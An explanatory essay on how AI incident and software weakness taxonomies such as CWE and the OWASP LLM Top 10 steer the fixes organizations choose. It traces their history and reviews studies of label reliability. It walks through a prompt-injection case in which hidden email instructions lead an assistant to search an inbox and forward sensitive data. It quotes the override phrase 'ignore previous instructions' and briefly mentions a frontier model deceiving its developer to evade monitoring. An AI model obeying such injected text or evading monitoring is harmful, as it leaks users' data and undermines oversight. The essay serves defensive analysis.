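# How AI incident taxonomies shape which safety fixes organizations adopt

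## Weaknesses, incidents and the route from a label to a fix

An AI incident taxonomy sorts the failures of AI systems, either by cause or by the harm that followed. Software security has used similar taxonomies for decades. Its main catalogue, the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), pairs descriptions of flaws with advice on preventing them. MITRE, the non-profit that maintains CWE, expects accurate labels to lead organizations to lasting fixes. That is plausible but hard to test, because a company's choice of fix also depends on money, customers and legal duties, any of which may also influence the label.

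An attacker can target an assistant that summarizes a person's email by sending that person a message with hidden instructions. If the assistant's language model follows them, it can search the inbox for sensitive material and forward what it finds. *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency* describes a very similar scenario. It is part of a list of security risks that the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit, publishes for developers of language-model applications. OWASP attributes the problem to excessive agency because the assistant only had to read mail, but the developer chose a plugin that could also send it. The remedies follow from that diagnosis. The developer can switch to a plugin that only reads mail, log in to the mail service with read-only permission, or make the user press "send" on every draft.

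CWE has an entry that fits the same leak but leads to a different fix. GCVE's *CWE-1427 Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting*, a page in a European vulnerability database that reproduces the entry, locates the flaw in how a product builds prompts from outside text. MITRE lists sanitizing user-controlled input among the mitigations and rates its effectiveness "High". A developer who starts from this entry will probably write a filter and leave the assistant able to send mail.

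Both labels fit the facts. CWE also has an entry for something like OWASP's reading, and GCVE's *CWE-250 Execution with Unnecessary Privileges* advises running code with the lowest privileges the task requires. *EchoLeak* (2025) describes the scenario in a real product, where a crafted email could lead Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant with access to its user's mail and files, to disclose that user's data.

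### What the records contain

A weakness is a type of flaw in design, code or configuration that can lead to vulnerabilities, such as a missing bounds check. A vulnerability is a specific exploitable flaw in a specific product. Many vulnerabilities can share one weakness, regardless of vendor or programming language, according to MITRE's *CVE → CWE "Root Cause Mapping" Guidance*. An AI incident is an event in which an AI system plays a part in harm, and some definitions also count near misses. The Copilot flaw was a vulnerability from the day Microsoft shipped it. It would become an incident only if somebody's data leaked, or nearly did, and the public record lists no known exploitation.

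Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) is the public list that gives each disclosed software vulnerability its own identifier. A CVE Numbering Authority (CNA), often the product's vendor, issues the identifier and can attach a CWE label and a severity score. NIST, the US standards agency, runs the National Vulnerability Database (NVD), which takes in the record and adds details such as scores and lists of affected products. CWE, the source of the labels, held 956 weaknesses when version 5.0 came out in October 2026, according to MITRE's *News & Events* (2026), and arranges them in four levels from abstract to specific. MITRE asks analysts to choose from the two most specific levels where they can, and to name the flaw that made the vulnerability possible rather than the damage it allows. It calls this root-cause mapping and concedes that nobody yet does it accurately at scale.

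More of this work has been shifting to vendors. NIST (2026) reports that submissions to CVE grew 263% between 2020 and 2025. On April 15, 2026, the agency stopped trying to analyse every record and stopped routinely adding its own severity score where the CNA had already given one. In Help Net Security's *The case for fixing CWE weakness patterns instead of patching one bug* (2026), Alec Summers, who leads MITRE's work on CVE and CWE, welcomes labels from CNAs because these organizations know the product and can see the flaw in context. That is a fair point about accuracy, but it also means that the organization choosing the label is frequently the one choosing the fix, which makes it harder to tell which choice came first.

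### Prompt injection and three kinds of repair

The hidden instructions in the email are an example of prompt injection, in which a language model follows text from an untrusted source as if it were an instruction from its developer or user. A job candidate might, for example, hide a line in a CV telling a recruiter's model to approve it. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article by David C for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, traces the problem to how the models work. In SQL injection, an older attack, an attacker types database commands into a form that expects a name or an address. Developers can stop this with parameterised queries, which fix the command in advance so that the database never interprets the user's text as part of it. A language model has no equivalent separation. It receives the developer's instructions and the attacker's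 email in one stream of text, from which it predicts the next token (a word or a piece of one).

David C therefore prefers to describe the model as a confused deputy, a privileged component that an outsider tricks into using its privileges on the outsider's behalf. On David C's account, the model remains open to such tricks, unlike ordinary confused deputies, which can be fixed, so the designer's job is to limit the damage. Not everyone classifies prompt injection this way, as the CWE entry on input shows.

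A model-level defense is meant to make a model, or a second model screening its text, behave correctly. One example is training the assistant to rank its developer's instructions above anything it reads in an email. An architectural defense changes the surrounding system to limit the effects of any model output or coding mistake. For example, if the assistant has read-only access to the mailbox, it may still follow the attacker's instructions, but it can't send anything. David C cites a similar general rule, from an exchange between the developers Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista, under which a model processing someone's text drops to that person's level of privilege. While processing a stranger's email, the model would have only the access that the stranger has.

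A local patch corrects one place in the code and leaves the design unchanged. For example, a programmer might add a missing bounds check to one function, but other functions can still contain the same mistake. In the email case, the closest equivalent would be a rule that blocks the phrase "ignore previous instructions". David C warns against relying on such rules because an attacker can keep rephrasing the request indefinitely.

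### How a label could change a fix

A category would influence fixes most directly through the advice attached to it. A developer looks up the label, reads the mitigations and does what they recommend. Such advice also spreads easily to other organizations. For example, Android Developers' *Mitigate excessive agency vulnerabilities* adopts OWASP's term and its diagnosis that the scope of the model's actions is too broad. A researcher could test whether the advice matters by giving developers the same failure under different labels and comparing their proposed repairs. Evidence from real records would need to show that the label came before the repair, and that the repair matched the entry's advice where a rival entry would have recommended something different. Timing alone can rule out some cases. Microsoft published the Copilot vulnerability in June 2025 and changed its CWE label in February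 2026. According to SOC Prime's *CVE-2025-32711 Vulnerability*, Microsoft's advisory described the issue as fully resolved, with no action required from customers. The second label almost certainly came too late to guide that repair.

A label might also decide which team gets the problem. A ticket marked "input validation" could go to the people who write prompts and filters, and one marked "access control" to those who manage permissions, and each team would probably use the tools it controls. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) explains that routing by severity is a recognized part of incident detection. Severity is not the same as type, however. The choice of team may matter because, according to Summers, a security operations centre, which watches for attacks and responds to them, cannot carry out root-cause repairs without engineering time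 from elsewhere in the business. Ticket histories would confirm that labels affect fixes in this way if they showed similar failures going to different teams because of their category and receiving different kinds of repair. A company whose repairs changed after it changed its routing rules would be stronger evidence.

Rankings of weaknesses may also influence budgets. Each year MITRE ranks the 25 most dangerous software weaknesses, and for 2025 it drew on the weaknesses behind 39,080 CVE records. MITRE called the list "a powerful guide for investments, policies, and practices", as quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *Top 25 Most Dangerous Software Weaknesses of 2025 Revealed* (2025). OWASP used incident counts in its LLM Top 10 for the first time in 2026. According to Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), OWASP collected 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases and found enough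 detail to classify 6,639 of them. These data received a quarter of the weight in the ranking, and a vote of practitioners received the rest. Prompt injection came first on the final list but would have missed the top ten on incident counts alone. OWASP's explanation, quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026), is that teams already work hard to prevent injection, so fewer clean exploits reach a public database. If so, a budget based on the counts would take money away from a defense because it was working. To test whether rankings affect spending at all, one could check whether spending shifted after a category changed rank, ideally in a case where the counting method had changed but the failures had not.

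Labels could influence which flaws get fixed through tools and contracts, even if nobody reads the catalogue entry. Static analysis tools, which scan code for flaws without running it, have long used CWE, and MITRE intended the catalogue to help buyers compare the coverage of these tools and write its categories into contracts. A scanner or contract can easily miss a flaw that has no category. There is good evidence that software depends on these labels. When MITRE changed its data format in CWE 5.0, it warned organizations that the change could break their security tools and reporting pipelines, and it kept publishing the old format in parallel. This shows that the labels are used, but not that they lead to repairs, since a scanner's report can go unread. Confirming that effect would require evidence that repairs increased for the weaknesses a tool or contract named, compared with similar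 weaknesses it left out.

Finally, a definition can determine whether a case is recorded at all. Suppose the user notices the assistant's draft to the attacker and deletes it. The AI Incident Database, a public collection, accepts events of "near harm", so it could include this case. Sidhu and colleagues read the European Union's AI Act as requiring reports of a "serious incident" mainly when harm has occurred, with deadlines of two to fifteen days depending on the harm. On that reading, the near miss would not have to be reported. California's law SB 53 covers some events before any harm occurs, including certain cases where a frontier model deceives its own developer to get around monitoring. To test whether reporting definitions affect fixes, researchers could compare similar failures on either side of a reporting threshold, or before and after the threshold moved, and check whether organizations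 repaired the reportable ones more often or more thoroughly.

In all of these tests, cost, customers or law could explain both the label and the fix. For example, a company might sell its assistant mainly for what it can do with a mailbox. Removing access would damage the product, so the company installs a filter and then describes the flaw as bad input handling. The label matches the fix but did not influence it. The tradeoff in this example is realistic. Microsoft lets customers limit which emails Copilot may process, and SOC Prime notes that doing so may reduce what Copilot can do.

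Customers and law can produce the same pattern. According to VPN Central's *NIST shifts NVD to a risk-based model as CVE volume keeps climbing*, NIST has since April 2026 given priority in the NVD to flaws that attackers are known to exploit, software the federal government uses, and critical software. Vendors have strong reasons to repair those flaws quickly, whatever NIST adds to the record. A correlation between good labels and good repairs would therefore be weak evidence that labels lead to repairs. Better evidence would come from cases where the label varied for an unrelated reason, such as an experimenter assigning it at random or the catalogue changing its categories.

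### Agreement, and what it is worth

If two analysts would file the same flaw under different categories, the label depends partly on who happened to be on duty. Inter-rater agreement measures how often people who classify the same case independently give it the same label. The raw percentage flatters them, since two people choosing blindly between two labels would agree half the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

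kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two analysts sort 100 flaws into "input handling" and "excess privilege" and agree on 80. If both use each label half the time, they would be expected to agree on 50 by chance (25 for each label). Kappa is then (0.80 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50), or 0.6, which means their agreement is 60% of the way from chance to perfect.

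The correction matters most when one label dominates. Suppose both analysts call 90 of the 100 flaws "input handling" and again agree on 80. The agreement expected by chance is now 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 82 flaws in 100, and kappa falls to about −0.11. The raw agreement is the same as in the previous example, but the analysts now do slightly worse than chance, and they never both label the same flaw "excess privilege".

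Unreliable labels weaken any count built on them. If 70 of 100 flaws concern input and 30 concern privilege, and analysts mislabel a fifth of each group as the other, the count comes out at 62 to 38. A manager who divided a budget by these figures would misallocate it. Errors that mostly go in one direction are worse, because they can reverse a ranking. Summers describes one such tendency, in which people new to CWE often choose a label based on the outcome of an attack instead of its cause.

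The Copilot vulnerability shows how the same case can be counted under different categories. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), a page from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, lists it under CWE-77, command injection. The change log at yack.one's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025) records a switch to CWE-74, a broader injection category, on February 20, 2026. Neither classification was CWE-1427, the entry written for prompt injection, under which GCVE's page listed only 19 vulnerabilities. A count of prompt injection based on that entry would therefore miss one of the best-known examples. GCVE (2025) also records different severity scores for the flaw, 9.3 out of 10 from Microsoft and 7.5 from the NVD. The scores differ because Microsoft judged that the attack could reach beyond the vulnerable component and alter some data, while the NVD judged that it could do neither.

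Even a label that analysts agree on perfectly may not help anyone choose a repair. Microsoft's title for the Copilot record is "Information Disclosure Vulnerability", and hardly any analyst would dispute that information got out. But the title fits both a leak that calls for a filter and one that calls for narrower permissions. Harm-based taxonomies, which sort failures by the damage they did, inherently have this limitation because many different faults can cause the same damage. Analysts or models can also agree because they make the same mistakes. Summers warns that a language model trained on poor CWE mappings will reproduce them faster and at scale. Two copies of such a model could label thousands of flaws with a kappa near 1 and map every one to the wrong entry.

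## How software weakness classification developed, 1976 to 2026

Researchers were sorting software security flaws into categories thirty years before CWE existed. The first wanted to warn the people who ran computer centres, or to automate the search for flaws. Later researchers needed to compare the automated search tools. These purposes largely determined which flaws each scheme covered, and for most of this history choosing a repair was a secondary concern.

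### Two studies of operating systems

The Research in Secured Operating Systems (RISOS) project at Lawrence Livermore Laboratory wrote mainly for the managers of government computer installations. Abbott, Chin and colleagues (1976), in *Security Analysis and Enhancements of Computer Operating Systems*, examined three operating systems and sorted their flaws into seven categories. Matt Bishop, a computer scientist at the University of California, Davis, later supplied short examples of each in *Vulnerabilities Analysis* (1999), and most of those below are Bishop's:

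- Incomplete parameter validation: a routine does not fully check the values that another program passes to it.
- Inconsistent parameter validation: one routine accepts a blank in a name when it grants access to a file, but the routine that revokes access rejects blanks, so nobody can revoke it.
- Implicit sharing of privileged or confidential data: one program signals to another by varying how busy the computer is.
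- Asynchronous validation or inadequate serialization: the system checks permission to open a file and opens it a moment later, which gives another program time to swap the file.
- Inadequate identification, authentication or authorization: the system runs a program by name alone, and an attacker substitutes a different program with the same name.
- Violable prohibition or limit: a user can manipulate data outside the area the system assigned to them.
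- Exploitable logic error: a user stops a program from opening a critical file, and the error routine then gives that user extra rights.

Abbott and colleagues used the term "confused deputy" for one case of incomplete parameter validation. A privileged service routine checked a user's values properly when the user called it directly, but not when the same values reached it through a second service routine. The email assistant has a similar problem, since the attacker's text reaches it through a mailbox it is supposed to read. Classifying the 1976 case as incomplete parameter validation attributes the problem to a missing check. Elsewhere, Abbott and colleagues criticized system routines that ran with full privileges unnecessarily, but they described such practices as "not direct security flaws", and none of their seven categories names them.

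They gave their advice on repairs in a separate chapter, arranged by who or what would carry out the repair (hardware, software, users or administrators) rather than by category of flaw. They observed that administrative and physical measures, such as restricting access to terminals, usually came first because they were relatively easy and cheap. Changing the operating system was much harder, since altering one module could have unexpected effects in others. Cost already strongly influenced the choice of fix, whatever the category of flaw.

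The Protection Analysis project at the University of Southern California was more ambitious. According to its final report, Bisbey and Hollingworth's *Protection Analysis* (1978), one aim was to identify techniques that could detect vulnerabilities automatically in existing software. *A Taxonomy of Computer Program Security Flaws, with Examples* (Landwehr, Bull and colleagues, 1994) describes the project's work and its outcome. The researchers recorded more than 100 errors from six operating systems, hoping to abstract patterns that a program could search for. They began with ten categories and reduced them to four, covering errors of domain, validation, naming and serialization. They thought they had a very successful method for finding errors, but they could not automate it, and researchers' attention moved to building systems without such errors. The team never published its database,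 which no longer exists, so nobody can check how well the four categories fitted the errors.

### Sorting flaws by origin

Landwehr and colleagues at the US Naval Research Laboratory described the early practice of searching for flaws and patching them as mostly endless. Some patches introduced new flaws, and analysts could not repair some other flaws because the system depended on them. Their taxonomy recorded how and when each flaw entered a system and where in the system it lay. They argued that a taxonomy "is not simply a neutral structure for categorizing specimens", because its designer must decide which facts to record and which differences matter.

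"A Taxonomy of Computer Program Security Flaws" recorded how each flaw was introduced, in the hope of guiding spending. If most flaws were accidents, an organization could reasonably spend more on code review and testing. If malicious insiders had planted the serious ones, it would do better to hire more trustworthy programmers, do penetration testing and buy virus detection. This is an early and explicit version of the idea that categories should lead to remedies, although these remedies apply to an organization's whole effort and offer little help in repairing a given flaw. Of the 50 flaws documented, 22 dated from requirements, specification or design and 15 from source code. The sample was not random, and the paper warned readers not to generalize from it.

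Landwehr and colleagues' scheme awkwardly counted viruses as flaws. Weber, Karger and Paradkar, in *A Software Flaw Taxonomy* (2005), repeated an earlier objection that the flaw in an infected system is some other defect, not the virus itself. Tsipenyuk, Chess and McGraw, in *Seven Pernicious Kingdoms* (2005), pointed out that classifying a flaw by origin requires knowing how it got in. Landwehr and colleagues themselves conceded that context can decide whether something is a flaw. Letting users install their own programs seems unsafe on an air traffic control system, but forbidding it on a personal computer would be ridiculous. Whether letting an AI assistant send email is a flaw similarly depends on context.

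Taimur Aslam's 1995 thesis at Purdue University dealt more directly with ambiguity. To organize a database of faults in the Unix operating system, Aslam wrote a decision procedure, a set of questions meant to lead an analyst to exactly one category. Tsipenyuk and colleagues considered his scheme the only precise one they reviewed. It was precise partly because its scope was narrow. It covered implementation faults in Unix and had no high-level categories for design errors.

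### Bishop and Bailey's critique

In *A Critical Analysis of Vulnerability Taxonomies*, Bishop and Bailey (1996) proposed that a taxonomy of vulnerabilities should work like the classification of plants and animals, in which each species has one unique place. Analysts could then count the known vulnerabilities in each class and direct their efforts accordingly. Bishop and Bailey argued that RISOS, Protection Analysis and Aslam's scheme all failed this test because the same flaw could belong to several classes.

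Bishop's 1999 paper analyzes a flaw that the Internet worm of 1988 made famous. A program called finger asked a server on another computer for information about one of its users. Finger was supposed to send a name of at most 512 characters, but the server did not check the length. The server stored the name in an area of memory called the stack, close to the return address, which records where the program should resume when the current routine ends. An attacker could send 536 bytes, with a small program in the first 512. The other 24 overwrote the return address and neighbouring data so that the server ran the attacker's program, which gave the attacker access to the system.

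The attack involved the server, the attacker's client and the operating system that carried data between them. Bishop classified the flaw from the viewpoint of each, then at higher levels of abstraction, where the return address is just an object that someone changed.

| Level and viewpoint | RISOS class | Protection Analysis class |
|---|---|---|
| Low level, server | Incomplete parameter validation | Improper validation |
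| Low level, attacker's client | Violable prohibition or limit | Improper choice of operand or operation |
| Low level, operating system | Inadequate identification, authentication or authorization | Improper isolation of implementation detail |
| Higher level, server | Inadequate identification, authentication or authorization | Improper validation |
| Higher level, operating system | Asynchronous validation or inadequate serialization | Improper change |
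| Highest level, whole system | Inadequate identification, authentication or authorization | Improper choice of initial protection domain |

Aslam's decision procedure did better but still classified the flaw in two ways. It was a boundary condition error from the viewpoint of either program, and an environment fault from the viewpoint of the operating system, because the flaw depended on a machine that kept return addresses on a stack.

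These viewpoints suggest different repairs. A programmer who looks at the server will probably add a length check, which is a local patch. Someone who looks at the operating system may ask why the computer runs incoming data as a program at all, which leads to an architectural defense, such as memory from which the processor cannot run code. Bishop notes, however, that Unix had to keep the return address on the stack and let the process write there, and that its hardware could protect whole pages or segments of memory but not single words. The most abstract classification was therefore not valid at the level of implementation, and a programmer maintaining the finger server could have made little use of it.

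The critique's worked examples show that analysts could disagree, but they do not measure how often this happens. Some of the viewpoints are also less natural than others. For example, few people would classify a server's flaw from the standpoint of the attacker's client. Even without that row, the RISOS column contains three different classes.

In *Software Vulnerability Analysis*, Krsul (1998) noted another problem with schemes that classify faults by the grammar of the program. Programmers can often correct a fault in more than one way, so its class in such a scheme is not unique until someone issues a fix, which then determines the class.

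By 1999 Bishop no longer required each vulnerability to belong to a single class. A vulnerability "can rarely be characterized in exactly one way", Bishop wrote, so a realistic scheme should let it belong to several. Each class should rest on one technical property, and an analyst should be able to answer yes or no to whether the flaw had it. Because coding and environmental faults may both contribute to a vulnerability, Bishop would ask about each separately. Bishop called the small parts of a vulnerability "primitive conditions" and proposed that preventing them would prevent vulnerabilities, including ones nobody had discovered yet. For the finger server, the conditions might be that it accepts a name of any length, that an overlong name can reach the return address, and that the computer will execute data. A designer can use such a list to find several places to intervene, rather than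 the one suggested by a single label.

### From PLOVER to the first CWE

According to MITRE's *History*, it began grouping vulnerabilities when it launched the CVE list in 1999. Labels such as "buffer overflow" were good enough for maintaining the list but too coarse for judging tools that scan code, because a buffer overflow has many variants and a scanner may find only some of them. In 2005 Steve Christey of MITRE revised the groupings into the Preliminary List of Vulnerability Examples for Researchers (PLOVER), which sorted more than 1,500 real vulnerabilities into 290 types. According to MITRE's *Sources*, PLOVER also included an index of examples that were hard to classify. In November 2005 Martin, Christey and Jarzombek argued in *The Case for Common Flaw Enumeration* for a shared public list to help the new code assessment industry mature.

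Tsipenyuk and colleagues presented *Seven Pernicious Kingdoms* at the same workshop. Two of the three worked for Fortify Software, and they meant their taxonomy to teach developers about coding errors, preferably through a scanning tool. They sorted types of error into seven "kingdoms", such as input validation, security features and encapsulation, and added an eighth for configuration and environment problems. They acknowledged giving up theoretical completeness for categories that working programmers would recognize. A scanner could detect every error on their list, and they placed little value on problems caused by "high-level unsafe specification decisions". Letting an email assistant send mail is a decision of that sort, so their taxonomy would probably not have included it.

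They also named errors after the attacks those errors allowed, which MITRE's current guidance on root causes discourages. In one of their examples, a version of Adobe Reader copied text from a document into a fixed amount of memory without checking the text's length. They classified the missing check as buffer overflow, under input validation.

CWE combined these lists. *Being Explicit about Security Weaknesses* (Martin, Barnum and Christey, 2007) reports that the first draft, in 2006, held almost 500 weaknesses. PLOVER contributed about 300 concepts, *Seven Pernicious Kingdoms* more than 110, and CLASP, a development process by John Viega, more than 90. Sixteen organizations, many of them makers of scanning tools, agreed to add their own material. Martin and colleagues called the assessment of such tools CWE's "current driver", though they expected CWE to have wider effects. Viega had recorded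 ways to avoid or mitigate each problem, but the people who assembled CWE were mainly trying to establish what a scanner could find.

### Views, levels and mapping marks

The early drafts arranged all this material in a single hierarchy, and Christey (2008) acknowledges in *The Evolution of the CWE Development and Research Views* that it worked badly. Many people had taken turns building it and placed entries inconsistently. For example, HTTP request smuggling was listed under "Web Problems", but cross-site scripting, a far better-known web attack, was not. Users struggled to find the right entry and made mapping errors, and maintainers accidentally created duplicates. Vague names added to the errors because people sometimes chose an entry by its name alone. "Often Misused: Authentication" sounded suitable for almost any login problem, but its description covered only reliance on one function,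 getlogin().

MITRE stopped looking for one arrangement that suited everybody and, in CWE 1.0 (2008), offered separate "views" of the same entries. The Development view groups weaknesses under concepts that programmers already use, such as error handling or pointer issues, and an entry can appear in several groups. The Research view arranges them by what the software does wrong and to which resource. It leaves out, by design, how people detect a weakness, when it enters the code, what damage it does and how to mitigate it, so weaknesses grouped together may need quite different repairs.

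The Research view has four levels, which MITRE had not formally defined in 2008:

- A pillar is a root of the hierarchy, a weakness that MITRE could not make any more abstract.
- A class is very abstract and usually independent of any language or technology.
- A base is still abstract, but a reader can infer specific methods of detection and prevention from its description.
- A variant is the most detailed and usually applies to one language, technology or type of resource.

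The finger flaw shows how the levels fit together. In version 4 of CWE, it is a stack-based buffer overflow (a variant), which is a kind of out-of-bounds write (a base). That belongs to a class for operations outside the bounds of a memory buffer, under a pillar for failures to control a resource throughout its lifetime. Each higher level describes the same flaw in less detail, which is roughly what Bishop wanted when he asked that a flaw keep its class at every level. The advice also becomes less specific, since an analyst can derive "check the length" from the base but hardly anything so definite from the pillar.

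MITRE gives every entry a mapping mark to steer analysts toward the useful levels. Bases and variants are generally "Allowed", as are some classes, subject to review. "Discouraged" mostly applies to entries so abstract that a more specific one probably fits better. "Prohibited" applies to entries that are not weaknesses, such as categories that group related ones. MITRE's *2025 key insights* (2025) suggests that the "Discouraged" mark may have led CNAs to choose more precise labels. That is plausible, but MITRE had also changed its counting method and no longer folded narrow labels into broader ones in its annual ranking. CWE-269, the entry for improper privilege management, had 219 CVE records under the new method. It would have had 633 if MITRE had added those of all its children, probably enough to keep it in the Top 25. One of those children is CWE-250, the entry on unnecessary privileges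 that fits the email assistant. Excess privilege could therefore appear to be a shrinking problem only because MITRE counted it at a different level.

Even with levels and marks, how a weakness is classified can depend on viewpoint. Christey found that many hard cases were chains, in which one weakness leads to another. For example, a miscalculation can leave text without its end marker, and the program then reads or writes beyond the buffer. A programmer might intervene at any of these three steps, and each has its own CWE entry. Other cases stayed ambiguous, such as a Java clean-up method that omits a required call. It has two parents in the Research view, one for failing to follow a specification and one for failing to release a resource properly. Christey suspected that such cases reflected differences of perspective and said that the team had not had time to investigate them deeply before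 release. In the same year, Mark Loveless, another CWE researcher, compared CWE with three outside collections of weaknesses and, according to MITRE's *Documents*, sorted the matches into ten kinds of fit.

### CWE 5.0

On September 29, 2026, MITRE published the *CWE 20th Anniversary Report*, a retrospective on the catalogue's origins, its growth and the development of root-cause mapping. MITRE hopes the accumulated knowledge will help prevent recurring classes of vulnerabilities. Fifty years earlier, the foreword to the RISOS report had expressed a similar hope that the same flaws would stop reappearing in different systems.

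CWE 5.0 followed on October 28. It added 16 weaknesses, but most of the work went into the format, and 1,179 of the catalogue's 1,477 entries had major changes. MITRE renamed "Category" to "Grouping" because people kept confusing categories with classes, which should prevent some labelling mistakes. It also added lifecycle phases for AI and hardware, whose development does not always follow the stages of ordinary software. Neither change affects Bishop and Bailey's argument. An entry can now specify the phase of AI development in which a weakness arises, or in which a developer should apply a mitigation. The phase in which a weakness arises corresponds to Landwehr and colleagues' "time of introduction". The mitigation phase could be more useful to someone choosing a repair, provided MITRE fills it in.

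The new "Dimensions" field comes closer to answering the critique. It identifies the aspects of a weakness that an entry focuses on, such as a behavior, a resource or a type of technology, and can also record how two related entries differ. For example, a child might differ from its parent only in concerning a more specific resource. An analyst can then tell whether moving between them adds detail or changes the subject, which answers a good part of the complaint about abstraction. The field also resembles Bishop's later proposal to break flaws into separate properties, but Bishop wanted a yes-or-no test for each property, while the field only describes the entry. MITRE's examples of dimensions also do not include whose viewpoint the analyst has taken, which caused most of the trouble with finger.

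MITRE can use a new relationship type, "Overlaps", to record that two entries cover some of the same ground. An overlap means the classification fails the 1996 standard, because a flaw in the shared area has no unique place. By Bishop's 1999 standard, recording the overlap is an improvement, although MITRE expects overlaps to be uncommon and Bishop thought flaws with only one classification were rare. The relationship is symmetric, so it does not rank one entry above the other. Organizations that stay on the older data format may see the new information only as a note or in a reduced form. If MITRE linked its entry on prompt construction to the one on unnecessary privileges, a developer who looked up the first would at least learn that the second existed.

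## Agreement studies: do analysts give the same software flaw the same label?

Bishop and Bailey showed that analysts could classify one flaw in several ways, but did not show how often they do. Nong, Du and colleagues published the first large measurement, *How Reliable Are NVD CWE Labels?*, in August 2026. They compared the CWE labels of 15,556 vulnerabilities in open-source software with the code that fixed them. About half the labels were the most precise available, and roughly 3% were wrong.

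Their audit measures whether labels agree with the evidence. Other studies measure whether two people agree, or whether two organizations have published the same label. These measures can give very different results. For example, two organizations that ship the same code in different products may label a flaw differently and both be right.

### The audit of NVD labels

Nong and colleagues started from MITRE's definitions because a model trained on NVD's labels would have learned NVD's mistakes. A language model rewrote each of the 842 CWE entries that MITRE allows for mapping as a form with eight fields, including the root cause, the conditions that trigger the flaw, the security property it breaks and similar weaknesses that people might mistake for it. For each vulnerability, a classifier takes the advisory, the patch and the vulnerable code as input, but not NVD's label, and fills in the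 same form. It then narrows the 842 entries to a short list, scores each by how well the mechanism matches, and gathers more evidence if the result is unclear.

When the classifier and NVD disagree, a second model from a different developer judges what the disagreement means. The full results were:

| Outcome | Vulnerabilities | Share |
|---|---|---|
| NVD and the classifier chose the same label | 7,732 | 49.70% |
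| The two labels overlap, typically because one is broader | 3,890 | 25.01% |
| NVD's label is a defensible alternative | 990 | 6.36% |
| The evidence contradicts NVD's label or gives it no support | 564 | 3.63% |
| The classifier is wrong and NVD is right | 2,380 | 15.30% |

Only the 564 cases in the fourth row count as errors by NVD, so the first row does not mean that half of NVD's labels are wrong. Two of the researchers checked all 564 against the patches and advisories and confirmed 434, about 2.8% of the sample. The exact-match rate is also low because the classifier could not choose labels that MITRE discourages or prohibits for mapping, such as "improper input validation". About 16% of the vulnerabilities had such labels. If none of those vulnerabilities matched, the rate among the rest was roughly 59%.

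Nong and colleagues tested the classifier on 100 vulnerabilities whose NVD labels two of the researchers had independently judged to be clearly right. It chose the same label for 85 and a defensible one for another 7. The same underlying model, given a single prompt and no tools for gathering evidence, matched only 46. These were easy cases, since the researchers had discarded every ambiguous or contested label. The classifier was plainly wrong on 8% of them, compared with 15% of the full sample.

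The count of NVD's errors depends more on the second model. In a separate test, it caught 42 of 50 known mislabels and raised one false alarm. If it missed the same proportion in the full sample, the true error rate would be about 3.3%. The rate could be higher still because nobody rechecked the 7,732 exact matches, where any mistake the classifier shared with NVD counts as a correct label. The second model's instructions also have it check whether the classifier's label is reasonable before it checks whether NVD's is wrong, so some real errors may be among the 990 "defensible" cases. Even if all 990 were errors, they and the 434 would make up only about 9% of the sample.

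### Which labels are precise

Labels matched exactly for 89% of cross-site scripting flaws, in which an attacker gets a website to run a script in another user's browser, but for only 18% of authorization errors, in which a program lets people do things they aren't allowed to do. The classifier was wrong in 51% of the authorization cases, and the evidence contradicted NVD's label in only 3%, so the low match rate does not mean that NVD usually gets authorization wrong.

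The category is evidently hard for a machine, and people struggle with it too. Summers told Help Net Security that "authentication" (establishing who someone is) and "authorization" (deciding what they may do) have no universally accepted definitions and that people often confuse them. This confusion makes labels less useful for choosing architectural defenses, because many of those defenses consist of narrower permissions.

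Exact-match rates also varied with the organization that issued the record. Wordfence, a WordPress security company, had a rate of 84% on 79 vulnerabilities, while Red Hat, which sells a version of Linux, had 39% on 324. GitHub and MITRE, which together issued 72% of the records, had rates of 46% and 49%. The share of labels that the evidence contradicted varied much less, from zero to about 4.5% among the 15 organizations that Nong and colleagues list.

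They call the issuing organization the strongest signal of label quality in a record's metadata. But part of the gap between organizations probably comes from the kinds of flaws each one handles. Nong and colleagues explain differences between programming languages the same way. PHP software looks well labelled because so many of its flaws are standard web vulnerabilities, and WordPress plugins are mostly written in PHP.

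The exact-match rate was about the same for critical-severity vulnerabilities (49%) as for medium-severity ones (50%). Nong and colleagues also report that the share of contradicted labels has grown, from 1% in 2017 and 2.5% in 2018 to between about 3% and 5% since 2021. The evidence for a steady rise is weak, because the share peaked at 6% in 2019 and was back to 3% in 2026.

### Mistaking the consequence for the cause

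The most common confirmed error was labeling a flaw by what it led to. In CVE-2026-26014, for example, a product encrypted messages with AES-GCM, which needs a nonce, a number that must never repeat under the same key. The product chose its nonces at random, so two messages could receive the same one, and the chance of this grows roughly with the square of the number of messages. An attacker who finds such a pair can work out the authentication key and forge messages.

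The attacker calculates the key from encrypted messages, but NVD labelled this flaw CWE-200, exposure of sensitive information. A developer who started from that label would probably look for a place where the product gives the key away, such as a log file or an overly generous permission, and would not find one. The evidence supports CWE-323, reusing a nonce. A developer who started there would make the nonces unique, for example with a counter, or replace the key before a repeat became likely. NVD's description mentions "the reuse of a nonce", so the analyst did not need to read the code to find the cause.

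Nong and colleagues sorted nearly all the confirmed errors into six patterns. In their examples, the repair that fits the evidence is often quite different from the one that NVD's label would suggest:

| Pattern | Share of confirmed errors | NVD's label in one example | Repair that fits the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consequence instead of cause | 23.1% | Information exposure | Make nonces unique |
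| Wrong sub-type within the right family | 21.3% | Out-of-bounds write | Add a missing end marker, so that the program stops reading in time |
| Wrong interpreter for injected text | 19.5% | Database query injection | Stop running text from a log file as Python code |
| Confusion about access control or identity | 15.3% | Missing authentication | Stop linking an outside login to a local account by email address alone |
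| Discouraged label on the wrong branch | 10.3% | Business logic errors | Reject language settings that are not on the known list |
| Unsupported extra label | 7.8% | Command injection, beside two correct labels | Sanitize an AI model's output before displaying it |

The second label is fairly harmless, since a programmer would check the limits of the buffer whether the program read or wrote past the end. A developer who believed the third label might use parameterised queries, which would not help, because the program makes no database queries. A developer who believed the fourth might add a login, although the program already had one.

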